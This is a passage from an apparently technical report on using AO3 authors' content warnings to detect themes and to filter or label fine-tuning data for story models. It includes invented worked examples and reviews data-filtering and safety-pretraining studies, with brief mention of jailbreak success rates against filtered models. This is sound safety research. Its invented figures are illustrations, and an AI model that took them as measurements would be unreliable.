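PAN's task page, *Trigger Detection 2023* (2023), defines all the warnings from the author's perspective. The teams were therefore predicting what authors would tag, and a classifier lost points for finding a theme the author had not tagged.

When a classifier is scored against authors' labels, missing labels lower its measured precision, because correct flags count as false alarms, and wrong labels lower its measured recall. In the previous section's invented audit, 7,200 of 100,000 works contain the theme, and authors have put the label on 5,000 works, 4,500 of them correctly. A perfect classifier would flag all 7,200. Measured against the labels, it would have a precision of 4,500 out of 7,200 (62.5%) and a recall of 4,500 out of 5,000 (90%), for an F1 of 0.74.

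XGBoost was weaker on recall, at 0.40. Missing labels can't directly explain this, because recall is measured only on works that authors did label. Either the classifier failed to recognise the theme, or authors had labelled works in which the theme hardly appears. When Wiegmann and colleagues tested only works with at least two tags behind every label, the macro-F1 did not change, so stray single tags are probably not the main problem. The classifier's failure to recognise themes seems to explain most of the low recall, though an author who exaggerates in one tag may well do so in two.

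It is unknown how much of the remaining error comes from the authors' warnings rather than the classifier, because none of these studies had people read the works on which the two disagree. Wolska and colleagues acknowledge that their non-violent group may contain some violence, and suggest that a working detector would make it feasible for experts to relabel the data.

### Finding the scene

An author's warning applies to the whole work, but developers usually cut long texts into pieces before fine-tuning, because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. A 200,000-word novel makes 50 pieces of 4,000 words. If only one piece contains gore and all 50 get the novel's gore warning, the label is wrong for 49 of them.

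Two of the PAN teams trained classifiers by copying each work's labels onto all of its pieces, then gave a new work a label if the classifier assigned it to a majority of the pieces. Their macro-F1 scores, 0.228 and 0.225, were below the simple baseline. Both teams also changed the balance of labels in the training data, so the copying may not be the only cause. But a majority vote can't detect a theme that fills only one scene. If one piece out of ten is violent, the work won't be labeled violent even when the classifier labels every piece correctly.

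A better rule would flag a work if any of its passages scores high enough, but this requires a very low rate of false alarms. An 80,000-word novel contains about 900 five-sentence passages. If a classifier wrongly flags one passage in a thousand, it has about a 59% chance (1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰) of flagging a harmless novel.

Published passage classifiers are much less accurate than that. In their 2024 study of five-sentence passages, Wiegmann and colleagues tested 11 models on balanced sets, where guessing would be right half the time. Most models averaged between 60% and 70% accuracy. The best, which they had fine-tuned on the annotators' judgments, reached 82% when one annotator's vote was enough for a warning. Its accuracy fell to 61% on passages found with different keywords from those used to find its training passages. The change in keywords affected the general-purpose language models less,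 but they tended to flag too many passages. GPT-4 flagged about 90% of the passages in the death category, although only half of the passages needed the warning.

Many of the errors were on passages that the annotators had also disagreed about. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, was right about only 30% of the passages with one vote out of three, compared with 70% to 91% of the others. No classifier can be consistently right about passages on which people disagree, so part of this error would remain even with a much better model.

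Whole scenes are probably a better unit than five sentences, because they include more context and follow the structure of the story. Zmanovskii (2025) describes a system for Russian screenplays that splits a script into scenes, uses a small fine-tuned language model to look for violence, sex and three other kinds of content, then assigns an age rating. Zmanovskii reports 80% accuracy for the ratings and 80% to 95% precision for the splitting, depending on the script's format. Fan fiction is likely to be harder to split, because screenplays usually mark each new scene with a heading and stories often don't.

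### How newer language models do

No language model from 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published score on AO3's own labels. The closest result is from Bandela and colleagues, who labelled Reddit posts with the seven broad categories of the Webis corpus. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a definition of each category and the three most similar human-labelled posts. Its macro-F1 was 0.78. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, reached 0.72 at best.

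Bandela and colleagues also ran a classifier that Wiegmann and colleagues had trained on AO3, and it scored only 0.37. They conclude that a tool trained on fan fiction may not work well on Reddit. The comparison is harsh, though, because they used the Longformer, the weakest of the four classifiers even on AO3, and had narrowed some of the definitions. "Medical", for example, covered only medical details connected with abortion, miscarriage or sexual violence. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about training a classifier on AO3 and using it on stories from elsewhere.

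It is unclear whether fine-tuning a model works better than giving it instructions. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2025) found that fine-tuned language models beat OpenAI's general models by 10% to 15% on posts in six categories, including self-harm and explicit sex. But on the Reddit data, the best model that Bandela and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.76, slightly below GPT-4o-mini with instructions. Fine-tuning probably helps most when the texts to be labelled closely resemble the training texts. Instructions let a developer change a definition without collecting new labels.

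Instructed models may also miss cases. Gupta and colleagues used one as their judge, and they think their figures for explicit content and fan fiction are probably too low. Studies of newer models have often examined other abilities and behaviors. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) records how six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, talk about a book, such as whether they refuse or add a warning, but it doesn't test whether they can find a scene in a text.

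Today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini, and many can process a whole novel at once. They would probably find most scenes that fit a clear definition, such as "an adult hits a child". They could still score poorly against AO3's labels, as the perfect classifier in the example did, so a developer should test them on works that people have read.

### Learning from incomplete labels

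The AO3 classifiers treat a work without a label as free of the theme, whereas positive-unlabelled learning treats it as undecided. In its simplest form, this method assumes that labels are never wrong and that authors label a fixed share *c* of the works that contain the theme, with the labelled works being a random sample. *c* is then the label recall.

A work has the label only if it contains the theme and its author labelled it. For works with similar text, this gives:

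P(label) = P(theme) × *c*, so P(theme) = P(label) ÷ *c*

An ordinary classifier that separates labelled from unlabelled works estimates the probability that a work is labelled. If the estimate is 0.4 for a certain kind of work, and authors label 80% of the works that contain the theme, the probability that a work of that kind contains the theme is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5.

If 50 of 100 similar works contain a theme and 40 of those 50 are labelled for it, a work has a 50% chance of containing the theme before anyone checks its label. The other 10 works with the theme are among the 60 unlabelled ones, so an unlabelled work has a one in six chance, or about 17%. A developer choosing which unlabelled works to read needs the second figure.

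The method requires a value for *c*, ideally from an audit, and assumes that *c* is the same for every kind of story. That assumption fails when authors leave out a warning to protect a plot twist. The table shows invented figures for a label that warns of a main character's death.

| Genre | Works | Works with a death | Works with the label | P(label) | P(label) ÷ *c* | True share with a death |
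|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy | 125 | 100 | 95 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 0.80 |
| Mystery | 200 | 100 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Authors have labelled 115 of the 200 works with a death, so *c* is 0.575. Dividing by *c* gives mysteries a 17% chance of containing a death, when the true share is 50%. It gives tragedies a 132% chance, which is impossible and shows that the assumption is wrong. The 17% for mysteries, however, would look plausible without an audit.

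Some of these authors use the opt-out label, so a developer should at least analyse opt-out works separately. Estimating *c* separately for each genre would also help, but each estimate needs its own audit. A similar problem arises within genres, because authors are probably more likely to tag a theme that runs through the story than one that appears in only one scene. The works with missing labels then differ systematically from the labelled works the classifier learned from.

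### Tags, classifiers and human readers

A developer can select works by tags alone, by a classifier alone, or by both, with people reading the works on which the two disagree. The table compares these pipelines on the 100,000 works from the audit example, assuming that the classifier catches 80% of the works with the theme, labelled or not, that it wrongly flags 5% of the others, and that the readers make no mistakes. In the tags-only pipeline, the developer removes only works with the specific label, so opt-out works stay in.

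| Pipeline | Works people read | Works with the theme removed | Harmless works removed | Residual contamination | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags alone | 0 | 4,500 (62.5%) | 500 | 2.8% | Misses themes that authors didn't tag |
| Classifier alone | 0 | 5,760 (80%) | 4,640 | 1.6% | Removes harmless works with dark vocabulary; misses single scenes |
| Both, with people reading disagreements | 8,150 | 6,660 (92.5%) | 25 | 0.6% | Misses works with neither a label nor a flag |

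Tags take almost no effort to use but cover only sites whose authors supply them. The classifier can cover any text, but here it has to process about 730 million words, and it removes nine times as many harmless works as the tags do. The combined pipeline is the most accurate but takes by far the most effort, since reading 8,150 works at the corpus average of 7,300 words each would take about 4,000 hours.

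Two changes would reduce that to roughly 230 hours. The developer could remove all the labelled works without reading them, which would raise the number of harmless works lost from 25 to 500. For the 6,775 works that have a flag but no label, the classifier could mark the passages that led to the flag, so that people read perhaps 500 words of each work. They would sometimes misjudge a passage without the rest of the story.

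The classifier should also never score a work whose label it saw in training, because it may reproduce that label. The usual solution is to divide the works into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, and repeat until every work has a score. The works with the largest gap between label and score are the most likely to be mislabeled, and people should read those first.

Bandela and colleagues saved reading time in a different way, by checking only the posts on which GPT-4o-mini was least certain. They chose the cut-off after labelling every post in several batches of 500 by hand, which showed them how uncertain the model usually was when it made a mistake. This method would still have missed any mistake the model made with confidence.

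The 0.6% in the table is probably too optimistic for a similar reason. It assumes the classifier detects the theme as well in unlabelled works as in labelled ones. A classifier trained on authors' labels is likely to miss the same brief or understated scenes that authors don't tag, and no one reads a work that neither the author nor the classifier has flagged. People should therefore also read a random sample of those works.

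## Removing labelled stories from the training data

Once a developer has settled which stories carry a label for a theme, the simplest thing to do is to leave those stories out of the fine-tuning set. The case for expecting fewer volunteered themes as a result rests on four premises:

1. The labels find most of the works that contain the theme.
2. The model's habit of volunteering the theme comes from the fine-tuning stories and not from its earlier training.
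3. A model that sees less of the theme in training writes less of it in response to neutral prompts.
4. The loss of the removed stories is acceptable.

Each premise is probably partly true. No known study has tested them directly with story tags, so the evidence on the second and third comes mainly from experiments on web text, most of which measured rude language or knowledge about weapons.

### How much of the theme a filter leaves behind

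In an invented example, a developer has 1,000,000 works, and 20% of them contain a theme the developer wants to remove. Labels catch 80% of those works and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. The developer then considers also dropping works whose creators opted out of labelling, since they may contain anything. These opt-out works make up half of the works with the theme that the labels missed, and 10% of the unflagged works without it.

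| Training set | Works with the theme | Works without it | Total | Residual contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All works | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 20% |
| Labelled works removed | 40,000 | 784,000 | 824,000 | 4.9% |
| Opt-out works removed as well | 20,000 | 705,600 | 725,600 | 2.8% |

If *p* is the share of works with the theme, *R* the label recall and *f* the share of clean works that the labels wrongly flag, then after the first step:

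residual contamination = *p*(1 − *R*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Residual contamination depends far more on recall than on false flags. If *R* falls from 80% to 60%, contamination rises from 4.9% to 9.3%, and at 40% it is 13.3%. Raising *f* from 2% to 10% increases contamination only from 4.9% to 5.3%, although the developer loses another 64,000 clean works.

The two steps also differ in how many clean works they remove. Removing the labelled works discards one clean work for every ten with the theme, while removing the opt-out works discards about four clean works for every one with the theme. The assumption that only 10% of clean works have the opt-out label is also probably too low, since about a quarter of all works on AO3 had it in 2012. If a quarter of the remaining clean works had the label, the developer would end up with fewer works (608,000) and higher contamination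 (3.3%). If opt-out works contained the theme no more often than the other remaining works, removing them wouldn't lower the contamination.

The 80% recall figure is a guess, because there is no published audit to base it on. It seems plausible for themes that authors routinely tag, but optimistic for themes they often leave untagged.

Measuring contamination by number of works can also mislead, because a model trains on words. If the missed works are twice as long as the others, they make up 9.3% of the text rather than 4.9%. But a long untagged novel may have only one relevant scene, so the share of text that shows the theme could be far below either figure. A label filter should remove a large part of the theme, but almost certainly not all of it.

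### Whether the habit comes from the fine-tuning stories

Latitude blamed the unsafe content that remained in AI Dungeon after its clean-up on the base model, meaning the model as it was after pretraining. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of story endings, gives some support to the idea that base models lean towards dark material. The study truncated short stories at between 40% and 90% of their length and had four versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo 32B write the rest: the base model and one version from each of the three later stages of training. A classifier then assigned an emotion to every sentence.

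For stories from *The New Yorker*, about 47% of the base model's sentences expressed conflict, compared with about 20% in the authors' own endings. For three other base models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, 55% to 68% of sentences expressed either conflict or surprise and curiosity, compared with 41% for the human writers. The researchers suggest that web text over-represents emotional genres, but they didn't test this.

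The result shows that a model can already tend to write conflict before it is fine-tuned on the developer's own stories. It doesn't show that base models produce abuse unprompted, because conflict here is an emotional category, not a count of violent or abusive scenes, and the opening of a literary story may already suggest a quarrel.

The closest experiment on how far fine-tuning can change such a tendency is in *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on roughly 150,000 web documents, once with a non-toxic selection and once with a toxic one. This is the same procedure as fine-tuning on stories, but with web pages. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 short passages was toxic.

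| Model | No opening | Non-toxic opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| GPT-2 trained further on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Without a prompt, these figures correspond to toxic content in about 1.6% of passages from plain GPT-2, 0.4% after fine-tuning on non-toxic text and 10% after fine-tuning on toxic text. The choice of fine-tuning documents therefore changed the rate more than twentyfold, which is good evidence that fine-tuning data can largely determine what a model writes unprompted. The remaining 0.4% could come from pretraining or from toxic documents that the classifier missed. Gehman and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on an unfiltered, unlabelled sample, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 1.6% is due to leaving out toxic text.

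The last column is a concern for developers who want to keep dark fiction available on request. By the same rough conversion, the rate per passage fell from about 8% to 3.5% for toxic openings and from about 2.6% to 1% for non-toxic ones, a drop of a little over half in both cases. Training on clean text seems to have made the model milder overall, instead of teaching it to produce dark content only on request.

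A simple formula shows what happens when a habit has two sources. Let *c* be the share of fine-tuning stories with the theme, *s* the fraction of that share that carries over to neutral prompts, *b* the base model's own rate, and *w* the weight of fine-tuning relative to pretraining, from 0 to 1. Then the rate of volunteered themes is:

*v* = *w* × *s* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

The next table uses the contamination figures from the first example, with invented values of 0.5 for *s* and 2% for *b*.

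| Training set | *c* | *v* if fine-tuning dominates (*w* = 0.8) | *v* if pretraining dominates (*w* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All works | 20% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Labelled works removed | 4.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Opt-out works removed as well | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| No works with the theme | 0% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

If pretraining dominates, even a perfect filter leaves a rate of 1.6%, and dropping the opt-out works makes almost no difference. Real training won't follow such a simple formula, but a developer can measure *b* before spending anything on labels by running the neutral test on the base model. If the base model already produces the theme unprompted about as often as the fine-tuned model does, filtering the stories is unlikely to help much.

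### Whether less of the theme in the data means less in the output

The most systematic evidence, now a few years old, comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered versions of two large text collections. One set of filters removed documents that the Perspective API scored as toxic. The table shows results for C4, a collection of web pages. The last two columns again give the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25.

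| Documents removed | Data kept | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% |
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | 41.9% | 84.3% |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | 81.1% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | 71.3% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | 55.0% |

More filtering made the models' output less toxic, whether or not the opening was toxic. But removing the most toxic 5% of documents had little effect. To halve toxic output after non-toxic openings, Longpre and colleagues had to discard 39% of the data, including many documents that the classifier scored as more likely harmless than toxic. If the same is true of fiction, this is a problem for filtering by label, because authors are most likely to tag the obvious cases and leave borderline ones untagged.

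The effect was weaker on the Pile, a more varied collection that includes books. The strictest filter kept 60% of its data and lowered the figure for non-toxic openings from 44.4% to 31.4%.

In the same experiments, Longpre and colleagues also tried a "quality" filter, which keeps text that resembles books, Wikipedia and a few chosen websites. It raised the figure for non-toxic openings on C4 from 41.8% to between 44% and 46%. Toxic documents tended to score higher for quality than harmless ones, probably because books contain both polished sentences and strong language. A developer who keeps only the best-written fan fiction may therefore partly offset the effect of the content filter.

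These findings all concern pretraining from scratch, where a filter affects all of the model's training data, not just the fine-tuning stories. As in *RealToxicityPrompts*, the tests measured offensive wording in short passages, not themes.

### Whether a model needs to know the bad to avoid it

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models with about a billion parameters on C4 and posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive talk. They kept the amount of clean text the same and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. Without further treatment, the models trained on more 4chan were more toxic, at least up to 20%, as the third premise predicts. But after the researchers applied various methods to reduce toxicity, the order reversed. The table shows average toxicity scores, out of 100, for the models' continuations of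 sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

| Later treatment | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on model answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Li and colleagues explain the reversal in terms of directions. A network represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of numbers, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. They measure the entanglement of a concept *i* as the largest overlap between its direction *v*ᵢ and that of any other concept:

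*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

In a toy network that had to represent twelve features in four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled with the others as researchers added more examples of it. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text does not separate toxicity clearly from other features, so suppressing toxicity damages them too.

Strong steering reduced the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's, which weakens the steering result. The 4chan model scored 14.3 with medium steering, and the clean model scored 13.3 with strong steering, at about the same loss in prediction ability. On these openings, then, most of the advantage from 4chan data disappears when the losses are equal. The advantage remained large on a second test, which used statements about minority groups. The result from training on preferred answers is also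 stronger evidence, since the loss there was nearly the same for both models.

This caution probably applies less to a creative fine-tune, because the base model has already been trained on plenty of text about cruelty and abuse, and filtering the fine-tuning stories can't remove that knowledge. The result matters more to a developer who also controls pretraining, or who plans a later stage of training on preferred answers. Li and colleagues mention role-play as an area where leaving out unpleasant data could have unintended consequences, but they didn't test it.

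### What filters for weapons knowledge can teach

Filtering has succeeded most clearly with a different kind of content. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing text related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a classifier to check flagged documents from the last phase of training and keep the harmless ones. When tested without a choice of answers, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject. Their general abilities didn't suffer. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text.

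Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reports that filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data lowered a model's accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. It did not significantly lower scores on the other tests.

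Neither result transfers easily to stories. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small number of documents, and fails for what they call propensities, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. A model's tendency to introduce a theme unprompted is a propensity. Writing a scene in which a father hits his son requires no rare facts, and a model trained without any labelled examples can still put such a scene together from the rest of its training data.

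That distinction is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for it concerns a different question. O'Brien and colleagues draw on Li and colleagues' work with 4chan and on *Safety Pretraining*, in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on filtered and rewritten web text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, some filtered models in both projects were more vulnerable to certain attacks after safety training than unfiltered ones were. Such attacks, like jailbreaking, have no direct bearing on *v*. In experiments by Gehman, Longpre and Li and their colleagues, models trained on cleaner data produced cleaner text on ordinary prompts without later treatment. Filtering therefore looks like a reasonable way to lower the rate at which a model produces a theme by default, but a poor way to prevent the theme entirely.

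*Deep Ignorance* also found that its filtered models could answer questions about weapons when the prompt included a passage with the answer. By analogy, a story model trained on filtered data might still write a dark scene if the user describes it in enough detail, although copying a fact from a passage is much easier than writing a convincing scene.

Labels that score well on a test set can still make a poor filter. When Chen and colleagues tested classifiers for Anthropic's filters, a large model given written instructions had the best F1 score, 0.96. But adding it as a second step after a smaller classifier produced a filter that slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons. They suspect that their test documents, which other models had written, didn't resemble real web pages. A developer could likewise audit AO3's labels, find them accurate, and still see no improvement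 in the model's stories.

### Filtered story collections, and the missing experiment

Developers of story models have filtered their training data before, but they didn't measure how the filtering affected the themes their models introduce unprompted. *STORYWARS* (2023) describes a collection from a website where users write stories together, one chapter at a time. The paper used OpenAI's moderation tool and a toxicity classifier to remove sexual content, threats, self-harm and similar material. These safety filters and other cleaning steps together reduced the collection from 76,000 stories to 40,135.

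Filtering was less successful for *FairyTailor* (2021), a system that helps people write illustrated fairy tales. *FairyTailor* first used stories from a Reddit writing forum, after deleting offensive words and dropping every story that a classifier trained on film reviews rated as negative in tone. Many of the remaining stories were still unsuitable for children. The final model was instead trained only on about 9,000 extracts from hand-picked old books. Selecting suitable texts avoids much of the recall problem, because the developer no longer depends on authors to flag everything unsuitable. It works best for a narrow product such as fairy tales, where a few thousand extracts are enough.

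The closest published use of AO3's labels to choose training text selected works with warnings instead of removing them. For their study of short passages, Wiegmann and colleagues gave RoBERTa, a model for analysing text, extra training on 19 million pieces of English fan fiction from such works. They wanted a better classifier, and RoBERTa doesn't write stories, so their work provides no evidence about the themes a model introduces unprompted.

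A proper test would need more than a comparison of filtered and unfiltered training sets. Removing labelled works also makes the set smaller and changes its mix of fandoms, lengths and ratings, any of which could alter the stories. Chen and colleagues dealt with size by drawing on a larger pool, so that both of their training sets had the same number of documents. A developer with AO3 works could do the same and fine-tune three copies of one base model:

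- one on a random sample of all works
- one on an equally large sample without the labelled works
- one on a sample that still contains labelled works but otherwise matches the filtered sample in fandom, length and rating

The third copy shows whether the change comes from the labels themselves or from another shift in the data, such as one towards shorter stories and tamer fandoms. The developer would then compare the neutral rate *v* and the requested rate *r* across all three copies and the base model. If *r* falls as steeply as *v*, the filter has had the same effect that clean web text seems to have had on GPT-2.

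### What disappears along with the theme

The number of stories removed matters much less than which ones are removed. The example leaves 725,600 works, or more than five billion words at the average length in the Webis corpus. AI Dungeon used only 30 megabytes of training text. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic et al., 2026) used only about 6,000 public-domain books to fine-tune a model that beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the paper's own evaluation of writing quality.

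A filter is likely to remove stories about recovery first. A novel about a woman who leaves a violent husband and slowly learns to trust people again may carry the tag "Past Abuse" or simply "Abuse", and a broad filter treats it like a story that dwells on the violence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50,000 of the million works are about recovery and 30,000 of those have a label for abuse. Filtering would cut recovery stories from 5% of the data to 2.4%. A developer can limit this loss by filtering on AO3's archive warnings, which apply mainly to events a story depicts directly, and by exempting tags for past events, though some flashbacks to abuse will then stay in the data.

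The filter also changes what the model learns about the theme. In the example, the 40,000 works that still contain it are the ones whose authors gave no specific warning. Some of these authors wanted to protect a twist, and others presumably thought the scene didn't need a warning. The remaining training data would contain less abuse overall, but perhaps a larger share of it would be treated casually and passed over. This is speculation, though a developer could check it by reading how the filtered model's stories treat the theme when it appears.

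A work in the corpus that Wiegmann and colleagues built can carry several of the 36 warnings, and a story about abuse may well also deal with addiction, self-harm or mental illness. Filtering out one of these subjects therefore removes some stories about the others. Overlap does reduce the total loss when several labels are filtered. If five labels each cover 10% of works, removing all five takes out 41% of the set when the labels are independent, and only 10% when they always occur together. But more overlap also makes it harder to remove stories about abuse and keep a thoughtful story about depression. Before filtering, a developer should count how many works with each of the other labels would be lost.

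Crude filters can also remove writing by and about minorities. Gehman and colleagues cite research showing that automatic detectors overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity, as in "I'm a gay man", and in African American English. One reason is that detectors rely too much on slurs and swearwords. Authors' own labels avoid this mistake, since an author who tags a romance between two men doesn't do so by counting swearwords. But a developer reintroduces the mistake by adding a blocklist or a toxicity classifier to catch what the labels missed.

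Filtering by label can also do harm. The corpus has categories for racism, homophobia and transphobia, which a developer might remove to keep slurs out of the model's stories. Many of the works in those categories are presumably about characters who face prejudice, so the model would train on fewer stories about such characters. Fan communities also differ in how thoroughly they tag, so the filter removes more work from those that tag most carefully.

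Maini and colleagues propose rewriting harmful text instead of discarding it. In one of their examples, a web page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent gently explains racism to a child. This preserves the historical information and may suit a general model. It would suit fiction poorly, because turning every cruel scene in a novel into a lesson would remove much of what makes it a novel.

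### Whether the fiction gets blander

Zierstek and colleagues argue that fiction needs deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators, all of which developers train assistants to avoid. They say this helps explain why assistants' stories tend to over-explain and resolve conflicts too directly. Users also ask for characters who behave badly. Gupta and colleagues describe a request for evil versions of two video-game characters, with traits such as "sadistic" and "overprotective". A model trained on few stories about cruel characters may handle such a request poorly, even if it doesn't refuse.

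*Narrative Flattening* followed one model through instruction training and the reward stages after it. The study removed no stories, so it can't show whether removing dark ones makes fiction dull. By the last stage, the share of sentences showing conflict in the *New Yorker* continuations had fallen from 47% to about 7.5%, and the share of neutral sentences had risen from 13% to 45%. The human writers' shares were 20% and 29%. The style of the continuations also varied only about half as much from story to story as it did among the human authors.

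So a model can become bland even if the stories in its training data don't change. A developer who filters a set, fine-tunes an assistant on it and gets flat stories would need to test an unfiltered version of the same assistant before blaming the filter. The size of the effect is uncertain. The base model received only the opening of each story, while the later versions also received an instruction, which may explain part of the first drop. The researchers also didn't ask readers whether the flatter stories were worse.

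The paper's measurements could still help a developer judge a filter. Models fine-tuned on filtered and unfiltered stories could be compared on their share of conflict, how unevenly their stories move between topics, and how varied their style is. Some loss of conflict might even be welcome, since the base model's share was far higher than the human writers'. A fall to well below the human level would suggest that the filter had removed too much.

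How much loss is acceptable depends on the product. A bedtime-story service loses little by dropping every work with a label for abuse or an opt-out label, and it has good reason to go further and pick its stories by hand. With the same filter, a service that sells horror and dark romance to adults would lose some of the best examples of what its customers want. It might do better to remove only the few kinds of content it never wants to produce and keep the other works with their labels attached.

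## Training on the stories together with their warnings

A developer who wants to keep the works a filter would discard can use conditional training, which trains the model on every work with its warning placed in front. The model still learns from the dark stories, but as examples of what follows a warning, and the developer then asks it for stories without one. This method depends on accurate labels as much as a filter does. The model also remains able to write the themes the warnings cover, and may do so if a prompt contains the wrong words. The evidence comes from toxic web text, bad advice and a choice between Spanish and French, not from AO3's stories.

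### How it works

1. The developer writes a short label before each story, such as "Warnings: rape/non-con" or "Warnings: none".
2. The model learns to predict each token of the story from the label and the text so far.
3. When a user asks for a story, the service silently adds "Warnings: none", unless the user has asked for something else.

For a story *x* with label *c*, training minimises

L(*x*, *c*) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | *c*, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

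This is the ordinary fine-tuning objective with *c* added. Labeling a story's content in advance makes the story easier to predict, so the model learns to use the label.

The invented corpus from the previous section shows what the model would learn. Of its 1,000,000 works, 20% contain the theme, and a fifth of those lack the label.

| Label | Works | Works with the theme | Share with the theme |
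|---|---|---|---|
| Warning for the theme | 176,000 | 160,000 | 91% |
| Opt-out label | 98,400 | 20,000 | 20% |
| No warning | 725,600 | 20,000 | 2.8% |

If the opt-out works shared a label with the works that have no warning, 4.9% of that group would contain the theme. A model that copied its data perfectly would then include the theme in about 4.9% of stories under "Warnings: none". Filtering out the labelled works would leave the theme in the same share of the remaining data, because the same missed works cause both.

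Giving the opt-out works their own label, such as "Warnings: not stated", lowers the figure to 2.8%. If they were grouped with the works that carry the warning instead, only 66% of that group would contain the theme, so users who asked for it would get it less reliably. With a separate label, the model can still learn from the prose of all 98,400 works, and the service never includes that label in a prompt.

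A prompt with no label is risky. If the developer leaves the label off a random tenth of the training stories, the model learns that an unlabelled story can be anything, and it would respond to an unlabelled prompt by writing the theme about 20% of the time, as in the whole mixture. If every training story has a label, a prompt without one is unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. The model might then fall back on the mixture or on its pretraining, and nobody can predict which. The service should therefore add the label itself instead of relying on users to type it.

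*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes another way to deal with missing labels. The method puts information such as a web address before each document, then drops it at the end of training so that the model also works without it. This made pretraining up to 33% faster. If a developer ended training on the whole story collection without labels, the 20% mixture would become the model's default. Ending with only the works that have no warning would be safer, because the model would then treat a missing label roughly like "Warnings: none".

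Labels that cover whole novels cause a different problem here than in filtering. The "no warnings" group stays free of gore, but most training pieces from a novel labelled for gore may contain none, so the model would learn only a weak link between the label and gore. The requested rate *r* would fall, and the contrast between the two labels would weaken. A classifier could label each piece separately, but it would add its own errors.

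### Results with toxic and harmful text

CTRL, an early model of this kind from 2019, was trained on text that began with control codes, some of which named the text's source. Gehman and colleagues found that its Wikipedia code had little effect when the model had to continue an opening from the web. A label is only one piece of evidence about what comes next, and the user's own text can outweigh it.

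*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of labelling and filtering. The researchers pretrained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens of varied text. For the labelling method, called conditional training, they used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of each one. Across 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much, with conditional training when the model was asked for "good" text. Conditional training also reduced toxicity more than filtering did, and it kept the model's general abilities close to those of an ordinary model. The samples were slightly less varied, which matters more for fiction than for most uses.

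Two details make this less encouraging for a story model. Korbak and colleagues found that labeling sentences worked much better than labeling whole documents, and AO3's labels cover whole works. The method was also weaker when labels were added late. In a parallel experiment on personal information such as email addresses, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. Creative fine-tuning adds labels even later, after the model has been trained on most of the web without them.

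Maini and colleagues also compared early and late labels in *Safety Pretraining*. They inserted a special tag at random positions in harmful training text, making up 5% of each sequence, and left safe text untagged. While the model writes, a search procedure drops the half of the candidate continuations where the tag is most likely to come next. After further training on maths problems, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against a model trained with the tag from pretraining onwards and about 30% of the time against one trained with it only in fine-tuning.

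The comparison overstates the advantage of early tagging. The second model had ordinary pretraining, while the first seems to have also been trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons that Maini and colleagues created. Those additions alone lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20%. The test also measured whether models comply with harmful requests, which is closer to *r* than to *v*. The search procedure may be the most useful part for fiction. A story model that has learned to predict warnings could check, sentence by sentence, whether its draft is starting to need one.

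### Tags in story and image models

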